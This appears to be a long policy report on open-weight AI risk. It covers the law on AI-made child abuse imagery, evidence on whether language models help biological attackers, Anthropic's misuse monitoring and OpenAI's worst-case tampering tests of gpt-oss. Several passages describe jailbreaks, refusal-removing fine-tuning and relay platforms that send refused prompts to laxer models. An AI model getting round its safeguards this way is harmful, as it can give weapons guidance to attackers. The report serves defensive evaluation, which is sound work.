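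Removing abuse images from training data is still worthwhile, because training on such an image wrongs the child in it whatever the model later produces. In 2024 several developers, including Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, signed principles drafted by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Under these principles, developers should remove known abuse images from their training data and also keep depictions of children separate from sexual content.

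### Hosting sites and payment firms

Thiel had recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the models had safeguards. The company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off its Hugging Face page in August 2024, nearly two years after the model's release. By then people had copied it and made many altered versions, so the removal mainly affected newcomers looking for the original.

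Payment firms had more effect at Civitai. In May 2025 its card processor withdrew because the site would not ban explicit AI images altogether, according to 404 Media. That same month Civitai banned models and images of real people, and told users it needed the change to win over new payment partners. Most of the models of real people that the Oxford researchers found were on Civitai. Users had been sharing such models there for more than two years, and the loss of the card processor helped to end this within weeks.

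In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted, although the two counts used different methods and other copies may have gone to less visible sites. Even if most of the files survived somewhere, they were no longer all in one searchable place.

Payment firms have an advantage over regulators because they can act without a new law and websites cannot easily operate without them. But they act for commercial reasons, are not accountable to any court for the lawful material they drive out, and have little power over anyone who gives models away or accepts cryptocurrency.

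### Criminal law on the tools

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM was already a crime in the UK, but possessing a model adapted to make it was not. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "child sexual abuse image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition covers programs, electronic information and services, so it includes a file of altered weights. Matching sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

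The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. The government says that it will not criminalise AI developers, so a company can still publish a general image model that others then alter. Hosting sites also avoid liability if they did not know what a user had stored there and remove it promptly once they do. This gives them a reason to act on every credible report, but the offence does not require them to search for these tools.

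The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the offence did not take effect then. Ministers in London decide when it starts in England and Wales, while the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities set their own dates. On 25 August 2026, the official text still marked all three sections as not in force. Free Press Journal describes adapting a model in this way as already illegal, which confuses passing a law with bringing it into force. Until the offence takes effect, police can prosecute people for the images but not for the altered model alone.

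The Act also allows ministers to let approved organisations hold such generators for testing. Without that exception, checking whether a model could produce abuse material might be a crime, and developers would struggle to learn before release what their models can do.

The law has moved faster on adult imagery. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, became an offence on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). Making or supplying nudification tools is a separate offence, on which police received guidance in October in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

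The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, will ban AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's prohibitions apply to people who market an AI system in the EU, put it into service there or use it. Regulators will have a clear case against a company selling a nudification app, but an anonymous person who shares altered weights will be much harder to reach. It is too early to judge the ban by its results.

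Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, wants the law to go further and require companies to build tools that nobody can abuse in this way. Developers of hosted services can come close to meeting that requirement, but developers who publish weights cannot if Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard. Taken literally, her demand would rule out releasing any capable image model. A weaker duty to clean the training data and test the model after deliberate attempts to alter it would still permit release.

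### Detection and takedown

Platforms mainly detect abuse images by hash-matching, which compares the fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known images. It works equally well on photographs and synthetic images, but only after someone has identified the image and added it to a list. AI weakens the method because an offender can produce any number of new images that aren't on any list. The UK's border checks have the same gap. The government's factsheet says officers can scan a phone for known material in about 15 seconds, but the scan misses anything not yet in the police database.

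Takedown rules apply after an image has been uploaded. The new British law gives platforms 48 hours from a valid report to remove intimate images shared without consent, and also requires them to remove copies of the same image, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). The government can also set up a shared list of images for platforms to block. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has imposed a 48-hour limit since May 2026. These rules limit how many people see an image, but it can still spread through a school within two days.

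In November 2026, Ofcom proposed further duties for platforms to tackle CSAM, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's global revenue (IBTimes UK, *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*, 2026). Like the takedown rules, these duties would apply whichever kind of model made the image.

### Why late action still helps

No one can withdraw the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or the models of the 128 named victims, but some offenders give up more easily than others. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people look for an altered model and 100 of them will keep searching until they find one. If deletions by hosting sites, loss of payment services and fear of prosecution deter half of the other 900, there are 450 fewer offenders.

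Old copies also become somewhat less useful to offenders as technology improves. The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 in a single year suggests that offenders take up new abilities quickly, and the quality of AI video improved dramatically in 2025, according to the factsheet. An offender who wants the newer quality needs a newer model, which someone must also alter and distribute. With each new generation, developers have another chance to clean the data, and hosting sites have another chance to refuse altered versions before they spread.

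That argument is weakest for a child whose likeness is already in a circulating model. An old model can keep producing recognisable images of her, and an abuser has no reason to delete it just because better video models exist elsewhere. The useful measures for her are prosecuting people who keep or trade the model and quickly removing each new image. As of August 2026, the main British offence aimed at the model itself still had no start date.

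## Biological attack with help from an open language model

An altered language model gives a person who wants to start an epidemic only text. That person still needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to use them, whereas someone making abuse images needs only an altered image model. The case for restricting open-weight models because of biological risk therefore depends on how much the text helps. Researchers can measure this for only some of the steps in an attack, since nobody can let a whole attack take place.

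### The harm and the attackers

The harm is a deliberate outbreak of disease, and the threat model depends on its scale. *How to solve AI biosecurity* cites a case from 1984, when members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella. Hundreds of people fell ill and nobody died. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has planned for outbreaks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by confirmed counts. Steph Guerra, who led that work, notes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that the influenza of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. A model that helps someone contaminate a salad bar may be of little use for starting a pandemic, because a pandemic requires a pathogen that spreads from person to person and food contamination does not.

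Possible attackers also differ in skill and resources. A lone novice has no training and little money. A trained biologist already has laboratory skills and perhaps a laboratory. The FBI blamed the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, on a scientist at an army research institute. A funded group can hire specialists and buy equipment but may still fail, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did with biological agents in the early 1990s, before it killed people with nerve gas. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that non-state groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks with limited success because the weapons are difficult to build and use. It considered large attacks by states unlikely in the near term because such weapons are imprecise.

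A novice has the most to learn from a model but starts with almost no chance of carrying out a biological attack. If a model doubled a chance of one in a million (an invented figure), the chance would still be only two in a million. A trained biologist needs less help, and a small improvement might be enough for one who was already close to succeeding. Most public experiments have studied novices, so there is less evidence about trained biologists, who may be more dangerous.

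### From intent to release

Guerra told RAND that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway. She said an attacker must also obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and faces technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

| Step | What a language model might change | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It might make an attack seem feasible to someone who is wavering | Very few people want to cause a pandemic |
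| Information | It can gather and explain scattered knowledge and answer follow-up questions | A novice cannot easily tell a wrong answer from a right one |
| Materials | It might help someone get round controls | Suppliers' checks, cost |
| Laboratory work | It can explain procedures and suggest why something failed | Manual skill, equipment, time |
| Weaponisation | It might help with planning | Specialised skill and testing |
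| Release | It might help with planning | Staying undetected until then |

A model would plausibly help an attacker most with information and with planning laboratory work. The likely bottlenecks are materials and practical skill, though a model could still affect these indirectly. Guerra's team distinguishes three ways AI might add to the danger. It could lower the barriers to acquiring a weapon, help someone evade the controls on materials, or help design an agent that does not exist in nature.

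Novel biological design depends mainly on specialised tools that produce genetic or protein sequences rather than text. In 2026 scientists reported that AI models had designed entirely new viruses, though these infect only bacteria. Such tools normally require expertise, but a language model could reduce the expertise needed by operating them for the user. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents (models that carry out tasks with software) and found that they managed the first interactions with biological tools. Lee and colleagues did not conclude that the agents could design a weapon, and recommended targeted tests of that ability.

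Many of these tools and much of the data behind them are already public. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that she worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' proprietary ones. She would give legitimate scientists tiered access to the most sensitive datasets. A threat model that covers only the language model can therefore leave out part of what an attacker would use.

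### Advice from models with and without safeguards

Biology textbooks and research papers are on the internet, so a model has to offer more than facts to raise the risk. Anthropic argues that it can, because the internet contains contradictory and misleading information and a website cannot help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A sufficiently advanced model might provide that help, and might also supply practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down.

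A 2024 RAND study found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. A year later, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This conclusion concerns the quality of the guidance, and someone with good guidance can still fail in the laboratory.

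RAND has since tested "a few different open-weight models", according to Guerra, who does not name them. Her team found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced available. It also found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors. She would like safeguards that survive tampering, but doubts that anyone will achieve them. She adds that closed-weight models can be tampered with too.

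The result on safeguards agrees with what Casper and colleagues found for open-weight models generally. If a released model gives answers as good as a closed one's, withholding the next release will not keep that advice from anyone. But the capability comparison does not establish how much either kind of model helps someone carry out an attack. Guerra calls such tests "snapshots", because nobody can test the risk from beginning to end.

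Open-weight models also refuse less than closed ones, even before anyone alters them. *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous biological questions while still answering harmless ones. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, met the benchmark's standard for refusals 47.1 per cent of the time, well below the best closed models. This gap matters mostly for a novice who downloads the original version, since someone with an altered copy faces few refusals.

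Prompts alone can also be enough to get past a model's restrictions. According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard spent a week doing this with Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model then offered "a detailed plan for a bioweapon attack", among other things. This does not show that a biologist would have found the plan workable. Crimson Flare studied models whose refusals someone had removed. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026), its report does not establish that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with a model alone.

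### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether good answers lead to successful laboratory work. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

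The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All were closed-weight, but their safety classifiers, which are separate filters that normally block dangerous requests, were turned off. This made the conditions closer to those of a downloaded model.

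| Result | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the core sequence, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance as the main measure. People with models did better at growing cells, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and was significant only among those who attended regularly (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

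Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a person with access to models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies given their statistical assumptions, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success, made no difference, or more than doubled it. The researchers estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent.

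The same analysis estimated the gain for the core sequence directly at 1.32, again with an interval that included no effect. This estimate is well below the nearly threefold gain that multiplying 1.4 across three tasks would give.

The participants' difficulties help explain the modest gain. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for one of the tasks, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a culture dish. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them increasingly believed models would have helped.

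The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The finding of 5.2 against 6.6 per cent is therefore stronger evidence against the very large gain the researchers had planned for than against a moderate one.

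### What the trial can show about 2026 models

Open-weight models have probably passed the models that the participants used. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months in CAISI's 2026 tests, which would put it at or beyond the mid-2025 level in general ability. The upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to such models, to software that operates specialised biological tools or laboratory equipment, or to users who have become better at questioning a model.

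The trial's evidence on where people fail carries over better. Text did not make up for poor technique, and newer models will not necessarily change that, though they may make fewer errors about sequences and supplies. But more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Practical skill may therefore be less of an obstacle at some steps than specialists assume.

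Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. But they could work only during the sessions, while a determined attacker could spend years. The absolute success rates are therefore a poor guide to the chance of an attack. The trial is better evidence of the relative gain from using a model, but only for novices. The gain could be larger or smaller for trained biologists.

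### RAND's four layers of defence

RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against an AI-enabled attack, and Guerra groups them into four layers. An open release affects the layers unequally.

| Layer | Measures | Effect of releasing a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Safeguards for open models, managed-access programmes and secure platforms | Ends managed access to that model and leaves only removable safeguards |
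| Access to materials | Wider screening of products and customers | None directly |
| Detection | Real-time monitoring of model use, sharing of warning signs | Ends the developer's monitoring of downloaded copies |
| Response and attribution | Early warning of outbreaks, identification of the attacker, rapid response | None directly |

The layers also stop different kinds of attacker. RAND expects that cutting off information and materials could disrupt a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group can work around such barriers, so RAND puts more weight on raising the group's costs and its risk of getting caught. Guerra says that model safeguards alone would not slow a sophisticated state programme.

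Suppose, for illustration, that each of four layers independently stops 70 per cent of attempts. Then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, get through all four. If a release removes the information and detection layers, 0.3², or 9 per cent, get through the other two, about eleven times as many. Real layers are neither independent nor equally strong. A group that can defeat one may well defeat another, and a novice who cannot obtain materials fails even if every other layer is gone. A developer who wants to rely on the remaining layers therefore needs evidence of how well they work against the particular actor.

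The threat of being identified may deter a state, or a scientist with a career to lose, but it may not deter an apocalyptic group. RAND also warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. A released model, by contrast, is available worldwide immediately.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories order long pieces of DNA from commercial suppliers, which build them from the sequences the laboratories send. This gives a supplier an opportunity to intervene before a customer who has the sequence information receives the DNA for laboratory work.

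A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and its staff check the customer's identity, employer and reason for ordering. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order, and the supplier may ask for more information, refuse the order or notify the authorities. A match does not prove bad intent, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order material from dangerous viruses.

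Screening of DNA orders has gaps. Suppliers that do not screen can charge less than those that pay for screening software and specialists. Each supplier normally knows only what a customer has ordered from it, so a pattern of orders across several companies may go unnoticed. Laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines, which bypasses screening unless the machine's maker has built in a check. Screening does not cover pathogens taken from an existing collection.

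The databases are another weak point, because a list can contain only sequences that somebody has already judged dangerous. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls static lists insufficient for a world where people can easily design new organisms. It considered that ability well beyond the best AI systems at the time, though perhaps closer than it seemed. Altering a known sequence is a more immediate concern. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening. A team at Microsoft got past existing biosecurity safeguards and then fixed them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Suppliers can improve their software once they know of a gap, but a malicious designer who found one would not report it.

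The United States has relied on conditions attached to research funding to get DNA orders screened. Under a 2024 federal framework, institutions that receive federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that attested to screening their orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an enforced funding condition instead of voluntary attestation, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. A funding condition influences suppliers because many of their customers depend on federal grants, but it does not oblige them to screen orders from private buyers, which matter most if the attacker is a lone novice.

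In December 2025, the European Commission proposed the European Union's first common requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal would place duties directly on companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it, regardless of how their customers are funded. It needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

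Requiring every supplier to screen orders would probably do more to stop a lone novice than withholding one more model. The requirement would apply whether the novice learned from a closed model, an old open one or a textbook, and it acts at a likely bottleneck. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) likewise prioritizes better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks of digital records before DNA synthesis. Screening offers less protection against a trained biologist with legitimate access to a laboratory, because that person looks like an ordinary customer.

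### What Anthropic found by monitoring its users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases involved trained biologists doing work that could support biological weapons.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for Claude to prepare a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. According to *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026), Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The request had come through an intermediary platform that evaded regional restrictions. When Claude refused a prompt, the platform passed it to other models with more permissive safeguards.

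In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning studies of how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's most capable models, so the researcher did the work with weaker ones.

These were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help others recognise a natural strain that might cause a pandemic. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company described the cases as evidence of what its models could do, not proof that anyone would use that ability for a weapon. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts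 of potential concern in a 30-day period. That figure counts work that looked worrying enough to examine, not weapons projects. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

Even with those limits, Anthropic learned the direction of a project from thousands of messages and discovered a relay network from the route of a request, neither of which it could have learned from a single model answer. It could share these findings with governments and other developers. If the bird flu researcher had used an open-weight model on a private machine, no AI company would have had the messages. Funders, colleagues and suppliers might still have noticed the experiments, but probably later.

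Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator of the intermediary platform returned with new identities. Anthropic also had no control over the answer once a refused prompt had gone to another company's model. One careful company can achieve less by refusing as unmonitored alternatives become more capable.

Closed-weight developers can filter and monitor use of their models, but they can also fail to do so. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and the outside vendors that vetted them often did it poorly. An open release should therefore be compared with the monitoring that companies actually carry out. But Anthropic could still switch the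 filters on, which no developer can do for downloaded copies.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

Dario Amodei gave a broader reason for caution in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. He fears that sufficiently capable models could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons. He expects defence to take years even in the best case, and draws a comparison with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, attackers would have an advantage even when defenders have the same model.

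The claim about speed of attack depends on the words "sufficiently capable". Hong's novices had the materials and the laboratory, and about 19 in 20 still failed to finish a simplified sequence. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, though capabilities were advancing very fast. Well-funded groups have also failed in the past, which suggests they lacked more than information. But this evidence concerns earlier models than the ones Amodei is worried about.

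His claim about defence is stronger. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but manufacturing and distribution took much longer. A model can speed up vaccine design, but it doesn't build factories or run clinical trials. Some defences, such as respirators and cleaner indoor air, work against many pathogens and need no new design. Governments would have to install or stockpile them beforehand, which they could already do without open-weight models.

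Amodei was answering the July letter in support of open weights, whose signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Their argument fits software best, because a programmer who finds a flaw can send a repair to millions of machines within days. Nobody can update human immune systems that way. Most biological defenders also work for universities, drug companies or governments, which makes them easier to identify, so a developer could give them access without publishing the weights. But Axios notes that restricting what is public could slow scientific progress, and a researcher at a small institute may struggle to prove that she deserves access.

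*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work by a RAND team, also concludes that biology favours the attacker. It identifies one advantage for defenders, who have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers must work in secret. Cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode that advantage. An open-weight model helps both sides, but it may help attackers more here because it gives them expert advice that they could not safely request from a colleague or a monitored service.

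The attacker's advantage makes a mistaken release more harmful, but we can't tell from it whether a particular model is capable enough to matter. Amodei draws a similar conclusion. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Current practice falls far short of that. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes for such models, and most met none.

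The most informative test for biology would be a larger version of Hong's trial, with newer models and a separate group of trained biologists, but it would be slow. Hong's participants began work in June 2025, and the results appeared almost eight months later, in February 2026. During a new trial of similar length, open-weight models may catch up with the closed models being tested.

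## Checks and changes before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss and filtered training data

A developer can delay, change or cancel a release until it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards for open-weight models into five kinds, four of which apply before full release: choosing the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing what it can do after tampering, and giving limited access first. The fifth, tracing where copies go and how people use them, can inform the developer's later release decisions but cannot reverse a release already made.

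A developer has to choose the training data before the main training run, and may have to repeat the whole run if a filter fails. It can test the finished model only after paying for the training. For gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025, OpenAI left some hazardous text out of the training data. It later tested the model by trying to make it as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish it.

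### A worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model runs on a single specialised processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes. These hardware requirements would therefore stop few attackers.

OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, set a "High" threshold for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is a question of absolute risk. It also asked about marginal risk, namely whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

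*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the tests, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues ran at OpenAI. Developers had usually reported how often a new open model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this rate measures only the published version, which a determined attacker will change.

OpenAI assumed an attacker who had strong machine-learning knowledge, could collect specialist data and had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, it made one version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests and gave other versions extra training in biology or in hacking exercises. It did not release these versions.

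They then compared the adapted models with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 | Adapted gpt-oss against open models |
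|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | About 3 points worse | Not compared |
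| Attacks on a simulated computer network | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Most of these tests use harmless questions about skills an attacker would need at likely bottlenecks. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more biology tests. On these, the adapted gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

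The models still trailed human experts in fixing laboratory procedures. On the published procedures, every model scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. On the unpublished ones, none reached the experts' 80th percentile score of 36.4 per cent.

Extra training barely improved the cyber results. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could afford that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

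The model card differs from the paper in two details. It puts o3 ahead on unwritten laboratory knowledge as well, and it reports that no model could break into the simulated networks, even with hints. OpenAI tested the final release version for the card and a near-final version for the paper, which may explain the small difference in the biology results.

### The decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the adapted model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

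That conclusion is more cautious because the researchers gave extra training only to gpt-oss. The other open models could probably do better than their scores suggest if an attacker trained them too, which would make the true gap between them and gpt-oss smaller than the measured one.

The High threshold mattered more for this release than for a hosted product, because OpenAI could not monitor published copies of gpt-oss or add safeguards around them. It could do both for ChatGPT Agent, a closed-weight system that it had begun treating as High in biology in July 2025.

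### A baseline that moved during the test

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the assessment, and OpenAI cited their scores when it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had released a more effective model because the improvement was too small to matter, and "that process can then repeat". Any test against the current state of the world allows small increases in risk to add up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps does not carry open models up to High.

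OpenAI would stop contributing to such a series once a model reached the company's own High threshold. thezvi thought combining an absolute limit with a relative one was the right rule for a company determined to publish weights. But the absolute limit applies only to OpenAI, and other developers could continue to raise the baseline.

Benchmark scores also don't measure how easily people can run a model. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as gpt-oss-120b, which makes it harder to run. Two models with equal scores therefore add different amounts of risk if many more people can run one than the other. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

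### Outside reviewers without a vote

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent, and published its reasons for declining the other three urgent ones.

None of the reviewers could stop the release. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 working days, and that METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

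METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. The earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, missing it only on the test of errors in published procedures, so that one test might determine a model's classification. OpenAI replied that it weighs all the evidence together and has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell whether gpt-oss missed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin.

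OpenAI's claim about marginal risk is easier to check because anyone with enough hardware can run gpt-oss and the other open models and compare the results, although the original biology tests are partly private.

One of the reviewers' urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined was to measure how well an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give, since attackers can combine models. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless test questions, so the measurement would reveal little. That is a fair point about the existing tests, but it also means they cannot measure this kind of misuse.

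### Did OpenAI test hard enough?

Wallace and colleagues admit they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their specialist datasets were small, and they gave the models fairly simple tools. They also did not try adding back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. METR adds that OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

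However, OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods, which few attackers could match. In the cyber tests, none of the other methods the researchers tried improved performance by more than four percentage points. OpenAI's estimate is therefore strong evidence about what an outside team could have done in August 2025.

It is weaker evidence about later years, because anyone can apply better methods to the same weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

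Critics of open releases still gave OpenAI some credit. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw about a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High, according to thezvi, but he thought the release made the world safer on balance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, seeking outside advice and disclosing which advice it took. He also complained that OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test all its frontier models as rigorously.

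### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

Filtering gpt-oss's training data achieved little. OpenAI reused an earlier filter to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving those datasets. The two performed about equally well in biology.

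In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained a much stronger result with a controlled experiment. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, some of them on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

The filter first checked every document for terms common in papers on hazardous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the final stage and readmitted the harmless ones. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4 to 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing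 needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, chosen so that the answers were not dangerous. They found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

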